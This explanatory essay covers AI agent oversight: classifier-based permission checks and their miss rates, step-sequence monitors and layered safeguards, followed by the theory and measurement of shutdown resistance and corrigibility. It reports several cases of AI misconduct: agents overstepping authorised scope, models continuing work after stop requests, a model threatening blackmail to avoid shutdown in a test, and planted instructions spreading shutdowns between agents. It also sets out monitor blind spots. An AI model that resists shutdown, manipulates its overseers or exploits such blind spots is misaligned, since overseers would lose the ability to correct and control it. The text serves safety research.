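### How auto mode reviews an action

Claude Code's auto mode uses a second model, the classifier, to make such judgements. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the process:

1. The harness allows some actions without review, including reading files and editing files inside the project folder.
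2. It sends the rest, such as shell commands and web requests, to the classifier. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's requested actions, but not the agent's explanations or the results of earlier actions.
3. A fast stage answers with a single yes or no, under instructions to block if in doubt.
4. If the fast stage blocks the action, a slow stage reads the same material again and reasons about it before deciding.
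5. If the slow stage also blocks it, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to do the job.
6. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the harness stops the agent and turns to the user. If the agent is running with no user present, the harness ends the process.

Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations from the classifier so that they can't lead it to a bad decision. It also withholds tool results, because web pages and files may contain planted instructions. A separate check scans those results and warns the agent about anything suspicious. Without the withheld information, the classifier sometimes can't determine where a detail came from, such as the number of a job the agent is trying to cancel.

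The limits of three and twenty blocks are themselves a condition-triggered stop. In Anthropic's tests, the classifier blocked 0.4% of harmless actions. If those mistakes were random, a session would need about 5,000 harmless actions to reach twenty blocks. An agent that reaches the limit much sooner is probably attempting something it shouldn't, or something the classifier keeps misjudging, and either is a good reason to ask a person.

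### Error rates

Anthropic published its first error rates in March 2026. They came from three sets of actions: 10,000 real, harmless actions by its employees' agents, 52 real actions in which an agent trying to help went beyond what the user had authorised, and 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data outside.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Overreaching actions missed | Leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
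| Fast stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The slow stage nearly triples the misses, but it prevents far more false alarms than it adds misses. Suppose again that ten requests in 10,000 are dangerous. The fast stage alone would catch about nine of them and block 849 harmless requests. Both stages together would catch about eight and block 40 harmless ones.

The 17% is a rough figure because, with only 52 cases, the 95% interval runs from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic also drew the cases from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later, so they don't include overreach that nobody noticed.

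Later tests used different material. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) used deliberately ambiguous requests for routine software operations, such as cancelling jobs and cleaning up old files. Anthropic then had Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attack the classifier with synthetic cases. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) repeated the tasks from *Measuring the Permission Gate* on a newer version, seven months after the first run.

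| Material | Tested by | Share the check let through |
|---|---|---|
| Real overreach, March | Anthropic | 17% of 52 |
| Ambiguous requests, April | Ji and colleagues | 70% of the bad actions it reviewed |
| Plainly dangerous commands, August | Anthropic | 11% of 1,053 |
| Synthetic attacks, August | Apollo Research | 12%, then 7% after fixes |
| Ambiguous requests, November | Yang and colleagues | 54% of 24 |

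These figures don't show a trend. Even the two tests on the same tasks used different agents, and 24 actions are too few to establish an improvement. In April the overall miss rate was 81%, because over a third of the actions that changed something were edits inside the project folder, which the classifier never reviews. The classifier also raised far more false alarms on the ambiguous tasks, blocking 32% of the harmless actions it reviewed in April and 37% in November.

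Anthropic's most impressive result is weaker evidence for the classifier than it seems. A testing company, Trajectory Labs, tried 72 attacks ten times each, planting malicious instructions in material the agent would read. None succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But only about one attempt in a thousand succeeded without auto mode, so the models were already resisting nearly all of the attacks without it.

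### Limits that nobody stated

Most of the failures on ambiguous requests occur because the request leaves out a limit that the answer key applies. In one task, a user asks an agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets. The answer key allows the agent to delete only the user's own files, but the request doesn't say so. The agent proposes deleting a colleague's files, and the check approves.

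Yang and colleagues tested the checks in Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code, and collected 143 out-of-scope actions. In 132 of them, the agent broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in anything it had read. Switching to stronger models didn't reliably help. One stronger model seemed to cut Claude Code's misses from ten to one, but only because the model refused to answer at the slow stage, which Claude Code treats as a block. False blocks on a separate set of 224 harmless actions rose from 23 to 134.

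The checks worked much better when the request included one more sentence, such as a rule that the agent may delete only a named user's files. Across the three products, they had missed 67% to 92% of the 132 actions. With the added sentence, they missed 8% to 26% and also blocked fewer legitimate actions. When the agents repeated all the tasks with the rules stated, they proposed no out-of-scope actions.

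Yang and colleagues took these sentences from the answer key, so they were complete and correct. Real users will leave gaps, as Yan's participants did when they put off most decisions by choosing "ask". Still, stating once whose files an agent may touch is much easier than inspecting every deletion.

Clear rules don't remove every error. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly counted the user as having agreed to it. Even with the rules stated, Codex's check sometimes approved actions it had correctly identified as unauthorised, usually because the likely damage was small or reversible.

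### Judging a sequence of steps

An AI agent may be allowed to read a customer's file and to send emails, but sending an email after reading the file can leak the customer's data. In *SafetyDrift*, Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026) built a monitor to predict such violations. After each step, it records the most sensitive data the agent has read, the most powerful kind of tool it has used, and whether its latest action can be undone. Fixed rules use this record to assign one of five levels: safe, mild, elevated, critical or violated.

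From earlier runs, Dhodapkar and Pishori estimated the chance of moving from each level to every other at the next step. An agent at "mild" had a 13% chance of going straight to a violation, a 74% chance of staying at mild, and a 13% chance of rising to "elevated", where the chance of a violation at the next step was 7%. Its chance of a violation within two steps was therefore

0.13 + 0.74 × 0.13 + 0.13 × 0.07 ≈ 0.24

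Within five steps it was 46%. The monitor intervenes when this forecast passes a threshold set for the type of task.

Claude Sonnet, acting as the agent, ran 40 tasks repeatedly in simulated environments, and 72 of the 357 runs were kept for testing. The monitor caught 36 of the 38 runs that ended in a violation (94.7%), on average 3.7 steps before the violation, and wrongly flagged 4 of the 34 safe runs (11.8%). A model that judged each step separately caught 53% of the runs with violations and wrongly flagged 38% of the safe ones.

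The test was easier than the monitor's score makes it look, because the type of task alone predicted most violations. All 100 communication runs ended in a violation, as did 80 of the 100 data-handling runs, but only 6 of the other 157 did. A rule that flagged every communication and data-handling task without watching the agent would have caught 180 of the 186 violations (97%) and wrongly flagged 20 of the 171 safe runs (12%). The monitor scored almost exactly the same, so the results don't show that following the agent's steps adds anything to knowing the type of task.

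The labels are also crude. If an agent read sensitive data and then sent an email, the rules counted it as a violation even if the agent had removed everything sensitive first. Tracking what an agent has already read is still sensible, but it needs a test in which tasks of the same type often end with a violation and often end without one.

### The arithmetic of layers

Plants don't rely on one safeguard. If the operator doesn't respond to an alarm, the automatic shutdown should act, and behind it are relief valves and physical containment. The benefit of a second check depends on how often it fails in the same cases as the first:

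P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first has missed)

Suppose two checks each miss 10% of dangerous actions. If their mistakes are independent, together they miss 0.10 × 0.10 = 1%. Now suppose that half of the first check's misses always defeat the second too, and that the second catches 90% of the other half. The combined miss rate is

0.10 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.10) = 5.5%

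| Share of the first check's misses that also defeat the second | Missed by both |
|---|---|
| None | 1% |
| One in ten | 1.9% |
| Half | 5.5% |
| All | 10% |

In the third row, adding more checks with the same blind spot could never bring the rate below 5%. Two classifiers that read the same request will probably share many blind spots, and adding more classifiers could not enforce a limit that the user never stated. A person can also share a classifier's blind spots. In Anthropic's experiment with paid testers, 10.4% of the dangerous commands got past both the classifier and a tester, compared with the 9.5% expected if their mistakes had been independent.

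A second check is less likely to fail along with the first if it uses different evidence. The text of a command like "make clean" doesn't reveal whether it will delete temporary files or the source code. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents Caper, a system that first runs the command in an isolated container with no network connection and records its effects. A model then compares those effects with the user's task, and Caper either keeps the result or restores the container to its earlier state.

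A test of Caper used 102 tasks in which the harm would come from a project's own tools, along with harmless versions of those tasks that had identical requests and commands. When Caper's reviewing model was given only the text, it let 17.6% of the dangerous tasks end in harm and blocked 61.8% of the harmless versions. When it was given the recorded effects, it let 7.8% end in harm and blocked 1%. Under auto mode, 62.7% of the same dangerous tasks ended in harm. Caper covers only shell commands, and it can't undo anything that happens outside the container, such as a payment or an email.

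### Who watches the checker?

One objection is that automatic checks also need watching, because somebody has to notice if the classifier stops working or a new version gets worse. The same was true of Equifax's inspection device, which was also an automatic check.

People can test an automatic checker instead of watching its decisions. A program can feed it hundreds of known dangerous requests every night and raise an alarm if the catch rate falls. In Anthropic's experiment, auto mode's block rate stayed flat however long the session ran, so a long test shouldn't distort the result. Watching the decisions would be impractical. If ten requests in 10,000 are dangerous and the checker misses 17% of them, fewer than two of the roughly 9,950 approved requests are dangerous. Someone reading approvals at random would have to read nearly 6,000, on average, to find each one.

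Designers can also make some faults easy to notice. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code denies an action if Anthropic's server returns no verdict on it, so a check that stops responding soon interrupts the user's work. The nightly test has to find checks that wrongly approve everything, because they cause no such interruption.

The other reply to the objection is that people do better with a few well-chosen questions than with hundreds of routine ones. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from inside OpenAI. Of 10,000 actions by Codex, 9,280 stayed within an isolated area and needed no approval. The other 720 would each have interrupted a person, but a separate agent reviewed them instead and denied seven. In four of those cases Codex found a safer way to continue, which left three questions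 for the user.

A person can think properly about three questions, although OpenAI's figures don't show how well people answered them. The weakness is that no person saw the 713 actions the automatic reviewer approved. Some of those may have been unsafe, since the reviewer caught 90.3% of overreach in a separate test on synthetic examples.

On balance, the reply is stronger for ordinary work, where a missed action usually takes a few hours to repair. People still have to state the limits, keep the tests running and answer the few questions that come back to them, but they can do most of this when they choose. A miss rate of around 10% is far too high for actions that nobody can undo, so a person should still decide on those.

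These tests mostly involve agents that make mistakes or follow instructions planted by someone else. Trębacz and colleagues warn that their reviewer should not be seen as protection against a model that strategically hides its intentions.

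## Does an AI system have reason to leave its off switch alone?

One reason a model might hide its intentions from a reviewer is to avoid being stopped. For the same reason, it could look for ways around the harness, the classifier or the person who controls the off switch. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines whether a machine would let people switch it off. The paper quotes a 1951 radio talk in which Alan Turing imagined people keeping intelligent machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments."

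### Why almost any goal favours staying on

The usual argument is that an AI system has a reason to avoid being switched off, even without a survival instinct, because being off would stop it from achieving its goal. Suppose a robot always does whatever makes it most likely that its owner gets coffee. If somebody switches it off on the way to the kitchen, no coffee arrives, so the robot has a reason to prevent that. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead." An agent that pays suppliers or tidies an inbox would have the same reason. Philosophers call self-preservation an instrumentally convergent goal, because it helps with a wide range of other goals. The robot also has a reason to stop anyone from changing its goal to making tea, since its owner would then be less likely to get coffee.

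*The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) points out that an agent can make an override less likely without harming anyone, by complying, by becoming indispensable, or by influencing the few people who hold the switch. A company can also make its agent indispensable by accident if it lets the clerks who used to do the work leave. From outside, it could be hard to tell whether the agent had contributed to this.

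Some mathematical versions of the argument count goals. Suppose an agent's work can end in ten ways, one of which is early shutdown, and its goal assigns each ending a random value. Shutdown will be the best ending for only one goal in ten, so under the other nine the agent does better by staying on. In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues proved a much more general result. In environments with certain symmetries, keeping many options open is best for most goals, and shutdown closes nearly all of those options.

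Nobody picks an agent's goals at random. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) objects that what an agent would do under most other goals tells us little about what it will do with the goal it has. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) makes a related objection to a 2023 argument by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar, who assume that an agent is equally likely to learn any goal that fits its training. Thorstad imagines someone who comes across an unattended albino snake for the first time. A person who has learned not to steal will leave the snake alone, even if nobody has taught them about albino snakes. Language models also apply lessons to new situations, though imperfectly, so a model that has learned to respect people's requests may respect a new kind of stop request.

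The philosopher Dmitri Gallow calculated that an agent with randomly chosen desires would have no better than even odds of favouring its own survival. This is a good objection to counting goals, but it doesn't affect the coffee argument, which involves no counting. Clark replies that if a goal takes time to achieve, an early shutdown makes success less likely however the goal was chosen, but concedes that this shows only the direction of the incentive, not its size. A trained habit of stopping when asked could easily outweigh a small incentive to stay on.

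### What a corrigible agent would do

Corrigibility is an agent's disposition to accept correction and shutdown without resisting or manipulating the people responsible. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, give four conditions for it:

1. The agent tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
2. It doesn't try to manipulate or deceive them.
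3. It tends to repair safety measures such as shutdown buttons if they break, or at least reports the fault.
4. It preserves the programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down, and any new agents it creates are corrigible too.

The third condition would help the many organisations that don't maintain their off switches. An agent that met it would report if the stop script still pointed to machines the agent no longer ran on.

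Soares and colleagues argue that penalising an agent for deceiving people or blocking its shutdown button leaves the underlying incentive in place, so the agent has a reason to search for kinds of deception that the penalty doesn't cover. They compare such a penalty to adding a refrigerating element to a toaster that burns bread. They would rather build an agent that never has the incentive.

"Corrigibility" studies a simple case in which programmers may press a shutdown button while the agent works. The agent should shut down if they press it, and should try neither to prevent nor to cause a press. Any helpers it builds should obey the button too. If nobody presses the button, the agent should do its job. The programmers might try to achieve this by rewarding the agent for shutting down after a press.

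In this invented example, the agent earns 10 points for finishing its job, and the programmers have a 50% chance of pressing the button. The agent can divert effort worth 1 point from its job to lower that chance to 10% or raise it to 90%. The table shows its expected score for each choice.

| Reward for shutting down | Leaves the button alone | Makes a press less likely | Makes a press more likely |
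|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.0 | 8.3 | 2.7 |
| 10 | 10.0 | 9.1 | 9.9 |
| 20 | 15.0 | 10.1 | 18.9 |

The agent gains by preventing a button press if the reward is too low and by provoking one if it is too high. Soares and colleagues warn that an agent with too high a reward might deliberately cause harm so that the programmers press the button. Any reward between 7.75 and 10.25 avoids both problems in this example, but that range narrows towards 10 as manipulation gets easier. Designers would also have to change the reward whenever the value of the job changed. None of the proposals that Soares and colleagues examined met all their requirements.

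An agent that obeys the shutdown button may still leave its helpers running. *Human Control* (2023) accounts for this by distinguishing the agent's decision to obey from the actual shutdown of the agent and everything it started.

### Thornley's three theorems

Soares and colleagues assume that an agent maximises its expected score. Thornley (2024) reaches similar conclusions from weaker assumptions in *The shutdown problem*. The problem is to design a useful agent that shuts down when asked and does not try to influence whether it is asked. It arises for agents that can model the people in charge of them and interfere with what those people do. It does not arise for MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing system, which has no information about being shut down and no means of preventing it. Thornley uses "prefers" to describe how an agent acts, without implying that it has feelings.

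The First Theorem concerns an agent that can leave the button alone or tamper with it by trying to prevent or cause a press. Its choice affects only the chance of a press. The agent will try to prevent a press if it prefers the outcome in which nobody presses the button, and to cause one if it prefers the outcome in which somebody does.

The Second Theorem implies that a useful agent will seldom escape this by having no preference either way. Thornley imagines an agent that finds between zero and five facts, in either a short run or a long one, and always prefers more facts when the runs are of equal length. Suppose it is indifferent between three facts in a short run and two in a long run. It prefers three facts in a long run to two in a long run, so it must also prefer three in a long run to three in a short run. By the same reasoning, each short run can tie with at most one long run. At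 most 6 of the 36 possible pairs of a short run and a long run are therefore ties, and the agent has a preference in at least 30.

According to the Third Theorem, a patient agent will make sacrifices to influence the button. If the agent would rather find 101 facts tomorrow than 50 today, and sees no benefit in surviving a day in which it finds nothing, it will give up today's 50 facts to prevent a shutdown that would stop it from finding the 101 tomorrow. More patient agents will give up more. Patience also helps make an agent useful, because most worthwhile projects take effort now for results later.

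The theorems depend on the following assumptions.

| Assumption | In plain terms | Theorems |
|---|---|---|
| Option Set Independence | Adding a third option doesn't change how the agent ranks the other two | All three |
| Transitivity | If A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C | All three |
| Backward Induction | The agent thinks at least one step ahead | First |
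| Better Chances | It prefers a higher chance of whatever it prefers | First |
| Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries | Moving probability between equally good prospects makes no difference | First |
| Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation | It has no objection to tampering as such | First |
| Completeness | Given any two prospects, it prefers one or finds them exactly equal | Second, Third |
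| Pareto Indifference | Only its success at each step and the time of any shutdown matter | Third |
| Patience | It will sometimes accept less now for more later | Third |

To be sure that an agent won't tamper with the button, its designers have to make it break at least one of these assumptions. For each assumption, Thornley finds it unclear either that a useful agent could learn to break it or that breaking it would help. In later work, Thornley tries to drop one of them, completeness.

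The most natural approach is to train the agent to dislike tampering with its off switch. Thornley worries that an agent trained not to block someone's path to the button may learn only that, and might still build a decoy button or talk the person out of pressing the real one. The aversion might also be too weak, so that it holds throughout training but gives way when the agent meets an unusually good opportunity. Thornley does not predict that training will fail, but concludes that nobody understands these systems well enough to rule out either problem.

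### Thorstad's reply

Thorstad doesn't dispute the proofs, but argues that they don't support the larger claim that people would struggle to shut down an agent that was about to cause an existential catastrophe. Thorstad's reason is that nobody in Thornley's model has yet asked the agent to stop.

Thorstad's dog sometimes picks up something disgusting on a walk and drops it when told to. The dog would rather eat the thing than leave it, but once asked, it would rather drop it. An AI agent could likewise prefer to keep running but prefer to stop when asked. In Thorstad's version of the model, a person can first ask the agent to stop. The request is evidence that carrying on may be dangerous, which gives an agent that wants to avoid disaster a reason to stop. The agent may also care about respecting the request itself, in which case the assumption that it doesn't object to tampering no longer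 holds.

Thornley is right that it may be hard to make agents always do what people want. Thorstad replies, using a dog as an example, that an agent can fall well short of this and still avoid causing a catastrophe after an emphatic warning.

This reply is convincing for emergencies in which someone has raised the alarm. It is weaker before then, because an agent that kept its overseer from noticing a problem would never receive a request to stop. Most stops also concern much smaller harms. For example, an accountant might tell a payments agent to stop because some money is going to the wrong place, when the agent has 12 payments left. In such cases, how much weight the agent should give the request depends on how reliable it thinks the accountant is.

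### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues turn this dependence into a game between a robot and a human. The robot is considering an action that is worth U to the human. U can be positive or negative. The human knows its value, while the robot knows only how likely each value is. The robot's aim is to benefit the human, and it has three options:

1. Act at once, bypassing the switch. On average this is worth E[U], the expected value of U.
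2. Switch itself off, which is worth 0.
3. Announce the action and wait. A perfectly rational human allows it if U is positive and switches the robot off if U is negative, so the result is whichever is larger, U or 0. On average this is worth E[max(U, 0)].

Whatever U turns out to be, max(U, 0) is at least as large as U and at least as large as 0. The same must be true of the averages, so

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

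Waiting is at least as good as either of the other two options, and strictly better whenever the robot is uncertain whether the action would help or harm. The human's decision gives the robot information about whether the action is a good idea, so a robot in this position has a reason to keep its off switch working.

Suppose U is +10 with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2. Acting at once is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4. Asking a perfect judge is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8, because the judge stops every harmful action and allows every good one.

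The result depends on the robot's uncertainty. If the robot were sure that U was +10, it would gain nothing by asking a perfect human, and any chance of a mistaken stop would be a reason not to ask. The coffee robot is in that position because it treats its goal as settled. A robot also gains nothing by waiting if it thinks stops come at random.

Designers can't solve the problem by making a robot as uncertain as possible. A robot that badly underrates its judgement will waste good opportunities, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the loss grows when the robot has more actions to choose from. They also assume that the robot can learn about U only from the human. If it had another source, it might disable the switch, learn about U from that source and decide for itself.

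### Asking someone who isn't paying attention

Real overseers are not perfect judges. Suppose the robot's overseer stops 13.6% of bad actions, like the testers in Anthropic's experiment, and 3% of good ones, about the rate at which Claude Code's users refuse requests. Asking is then worth

0.97 × 0.8 × 10 − 0.864 × 0.2 × 20 ≈ 4.3

The robot gains 0.3 by asking this overseer instead of acting at once, compared with 4 when it asked a perfect judge. It would therefore have no reason to ask if a delay or an interruption lost it more than 0.3.

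| Who answers | Bad actions stopped | Good actions stopped | Value of asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| A perfect judge | 100% | 0% | 8.00 |
| A typical tester | 13.6% | 3% | 4.30 |
| A tester after fifty or more prompts | 5% | 3% | 3.96 |
| Someone who approves everything | 0% | 0% | 4.00 |

In the third row, the robot would do slightly better by acting without asking, even without any penalty for asking. With these stakes, an overseer has to stop bad actions more than twice as often as good ones for her answers to be worth having. Approval fatigue therefore weakens the agent's reason to ask, as well as letting dangerous actions through.

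Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also analyse imperfect humans, but of a more forgiving kind, who mostly make mistakes when little is at stake. If the robot's beliefs about U follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², then the advantage of asking over the better alternative is

Δ = σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × P(correction)

Here π′ measures how steeply the human's chance of allowing an action rises with the action's value, and P(correction) is the chance that she overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is the benefit of her knowledge, which grows with the robot's uncertainty. The second is what the robot would lose if her corrections were random. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of an autonomous car taking a toddler to preschool. The car is fairly sure what it should do and the toddler is a poor judge of driving, so nobody would want the car to let the child switch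 it off.

The testers who approved plainly dangerous commands don't fit the assumption that people err mainly on unimportant decisions. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) drops that assumption and covers any pattern of human error and any beliefs the robot might have. Its main theorem shows that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

There is no evidence that today's language models do sums like these before asking permission. The more realistic worry is that training might gradually remove the habit of asking. If developers reward finished work and penalise delay, and reviewers approve nearly everything, an agent that asks will score about the same as one that doesn't, or slightly worse.

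### When an order is mistaken

An agent that knows its overseer makes mistakes may also have a reason to ignore her orders. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) compares a robot that follows every order with one that uses the orders to work out what the person wants and then acts on its best estimate. The two behave identically if the person is perfectly rational. When she isn't, and the second robot has an accurate model of her, it does better on average, but it has to disobey sometimes to do so. As it learns what she wants, it comes to follow only the orders that are right.

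The less rational the person, the more the robot eventually gains by using its own judgement, though it also takes longer to learn from her. Milli and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car. It should give way to an owner who takes over because it is going too fast in snow, but it should not let a child switch to manual driving by accident.

This advantage can reverse if the robot's model of the person is wrong. Milli and colleagues simulated robots whose models left out some of the things the person cared about. These robots obeyed less than they should have, and sometimes did worse than a robot that simply followed orders. Robots whose models added irrelevant concerns were more obedient and still ended up doing better than the robot that simply followed orders. Milli and colleagues suggest that a robot should start by obeying every order while checking whether the orders fit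 its model. If they often don't, the robot should keep obeying. They recommend erring on the side of obedience until robots' models of people are reliable.

The off-switch example shows what could go wrong with a tired overseer. Suppose a robot proposes 1,000 actions, of which 800 are good and 200 are bad. The typical tester would stop 24 good ones and about 27 bad ones. Going ahead after a stop would lose about 6 on average, so the robot should obey. After fifty prompts, the tester would still stop 24 good actions but only 10 bad ones. Going ahead after a stop would then gain slightly more than 1 on average, so a robot that acted on its best estimate would ignore her.

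Discounting an owner's refusals would be a terrible policy for a kill switch. An agent that had learned to do so might discount strong evidence of danger, such as Summer Yue running to her computer, along with weak evidence, such as a habitual "no" to the fifty-first prompt. This is a good reason to follow the advice about obedience, at least for stops, since halting a good action usually does little harm.

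### How current models respond to a stop

Experiments by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues found that some leading models resisted shutdown to finish a task, although, as Thorstad reports, a Google DeepMind team eliminated this in three models by giving clearer instructions. The broadest recent measurements come from Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), in *ShutdownMod*. Their method turns a recording of any agent at work into a test:

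1. They cut the recording off at a chosen point.
2. They insert one of six requests to stop, such as a direct order, a notice that the task is cancelled or a warning that the budget is nearly spent.
3. The model can stop, postpone, refuse, or ask the harness to check whether the request carries the trusted operator's digital signature.
4. If the model asks for a check, it receives the result and then has to decide what to do.

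They ran 63,000 of these tests on seven models, using a standard set of programming tasks, a standard set of command-line tasks, and a collection of real conversations between developers and coding agents. The models failed to stop in 0.8% of the programming tests, 3.6% of the command-line tests and 1.4% of the tests based on real conversations. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol had failure rates of at most 0.3% in all three. The highest failure rate was 11.7%, for Qwen 3.8 27B on the command-line tasks.

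The results from real conversations are probably the best guide to ordinary use. In these tests, four of the seven models stopped every time. The tests were also hard to recognise as tests. Two other models rated how likely each transcript was to come from an evaluation, and their scores averaged 0.79 for the tests and 0.81 for real use.

When models didn't stop, they often gave unfinished work as the reason. After the budget warning told it to terminate immediately, Kimi K3 wrote, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget." This resembles the coffee argument on a small scale, though a model's stated reason may not be the real cause of its behaviour. Doubt about who sent the request can't explain every failure, since 61% of the failures in the real conversations came after the harness had confirmed the signature. Some failures were closer to clerical errors. In 18.5% of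 the explanations from those conversations, the model agreed to stop but chose the option for postponing.

A monitor that checked only for open refusals would have missed most of the failures on the two standard sets of tasks, because the models usually just issued their next command. To catch these failures, the harness has to check whether the model keeps working after a stop.

These are good results for the leading models, but they cover only half of the shutdown problem. Biyani and colleagues tested how models respond to a shutdown request, so an agent that manipulated its operator into never sending one would get a perfect score. Models have shown this kind of behaviour in at least one fictional scenario. Thorstad describes a 2025 Anthropic experiment in which Claude 4 learned from invented emails that a supervisor planned to shut it down and was having an affair. It threatened to reveal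 the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown.

The tests also cover only software work and goals that the user supplied. A model that picked up a goal of its own during training might behave differently. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released newer models, and their rates could be higher or lower.

### Stops from the wrong person

Biyani and colleagues gave each model command-line tasks and hid a stop request in the files and query results it read. The correct response was to keep working. They also repeated the tests with genuine stop requests but without the signature check.

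| Model | Failed to stop, with signature check | Failed to stop, without it | Obeyed a planted stop, out of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 |

All the planted requests come from runs without a signature check. In those runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro was among the most obedient models, but it also obeyed 26 of the 32 planted stops. Fable 5 obeyed only one, but it ignored nearly a quarter of the genuine requests. A model that can't verify who sent a request has to risk either obeying a planted one or ignoring a genuine one. With the signature check, Fable 5 obeyed every genuine request on these tasks, so much of its apparent resistance may have been a reasonable response to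 unverified requests.

The agent that shut itself down for a stranger using its owner's display name made the same mistake as Gemini. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes a way for an outsider to spread such stops from one agent to others. Someone who didn't own an agent persuaded it to save a link to a "constitution" that the outsider could edit at any time. A later edit added an "Agents' Security Test Day", on which the agent was to try to manipulate other agents into shutting down. A signature check would protect those other agents, as long as the manipulated agent had no access to their operator's key.

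## Which agent designs accept shutdown without a watchful human?

An agent can use a signature to verify that a stop request is genuine, but the signature doesn't give it a reason to obey. Several researchers have tried to create that reason by changing how an agent scores its options, so that it gains nothing by resisting. If such a design worked, people could rely on the off switch even if the agent were able to disable it. But they might still have to watch the agent just as closely to know when to use the switch.

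### Utility indifference

Utility indifference replaces a fixed reward for shutting down, which is easily too low or too high, with one that adjusts itself. The name goes back at least to a 2010 report by Stuart Armstrong, which *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (2017) cites. After a press, the agent receives

score for shutting down + (expected score without a press − expected score for shutting down)

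On average, this leaves the agent with the same score it would have had if nobody had pressed the button. If its job is worth 10 points, a press is also worth 10. If it diverts a point's worth of effort to preventing or provoking a press, it gets 9 whether or not anyone presses the button, so it does best to leave the button alone.

This design has a weakness because the agent can influence its "expected score without a press". *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) simulates a failure that Soares and colleagues had described, in which an agent builds a small arm that will press the button if the agent loses a gamble. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a safe job pays 10, while the gamble has a 30% chance of paying 20 and otherwise pays nothing. The gamble is worth only 6 on average. With the arm, however, the button stays unpressed only if the agent wins, so the expected score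 without a press is 20. If the agent loses, the arm presses the button and the agent receives 20 anyway. In the simulation, an agent with this kind of correction always gambled, even at bad odds.

*Human Control* proves that utility indifference can keep an agent under control and benefit its user, but only under several assumptions. One is that making the agent indifferent ensures the human stays vigilant and can still shut down the agent and its helpers. Another is that nothing the agent does early on can leave it unable to obey later. People would want the design itself to guarantee both. *Absolutist AI* (2023) also describes getting the balance exactly right as nearly impossible.

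An agent that is indifferent to shutdown has no reason to keep its shutdown button working. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) argues for a separate shutdown module, small enough for engineers to verify, that can override the rest of the agent even if its programmers have made large mistakes elsewhere. The agent should have no incentive to remove this module and a slight incentive to keep it. People would still have to test the button, look for helpers and decide when to press it.

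### Safely interruptible learners

In 2016 Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong asked whether a machine could learn from experience while people kept interrupting it, without learning to avoid the interruptions. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) reports that they define a learner as safely interruptible if it eventually learns the behaviour that would be best if nobody ever interrupted it again. The interruptions can't be constant, or the learner would have no chance to learn.

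Take an invented delivery robot that earns 10 points by crossing a yard or 8 by using a corridor. Half the time when it enters the yard, staff stop it because a lorry is reversing, and it earns nothing. Two standard learning methods rate the yard differently:

- Sarsa uses what the robot actually did next, so it rates the yard at 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5. The robot switches to the corridor and has in effect learned to avoid being stopped.
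- Q-learning uses the best next move available, whether or not the robot made it, and rates the yard at 10. The robot keeps using the yard, and staff can keep stopping it.

Q-learning is safely interruptible if the learner explores enough. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) explains that Sarsa and policy gradient methods are not, although a simple modification sometimes fixes them. Developers commonly train language models with policy gradient methods, which strengthen whatever behaviour earned a reward, so Q-learning's guarantee doesn't automatically cover today's agents.

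Hudson (2026), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, objects that the approach works only if the learner's picture of the world leaves out the learner itself and the shutdown signals. The delivery robot might meet this condition, but an agent that can read an email about its own shutdown does not. The result also concerns learning, and *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) points out that how a learner treats interventions matters during training but not for a finished model whose behaviour no longer changes. Safe interruptibility is still useful because it lets trainers stop a learner as often as they like without teaching it to avoid being stopped, though they still have to notice dangers such as the lorry.

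### Giving shutdown absolute priority

Some designs rank obedience above the job instead of balancing the two. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, gives the agent five separate scores, in this order:

1. Deference: it waits for a person's approval before acting.
2. Switch access: it leaves the off switch as usable as before.
3. Truthfulness: everything it tells the person is true.
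4. Caution: it avoids actions that close off future options.
5. The task itself.

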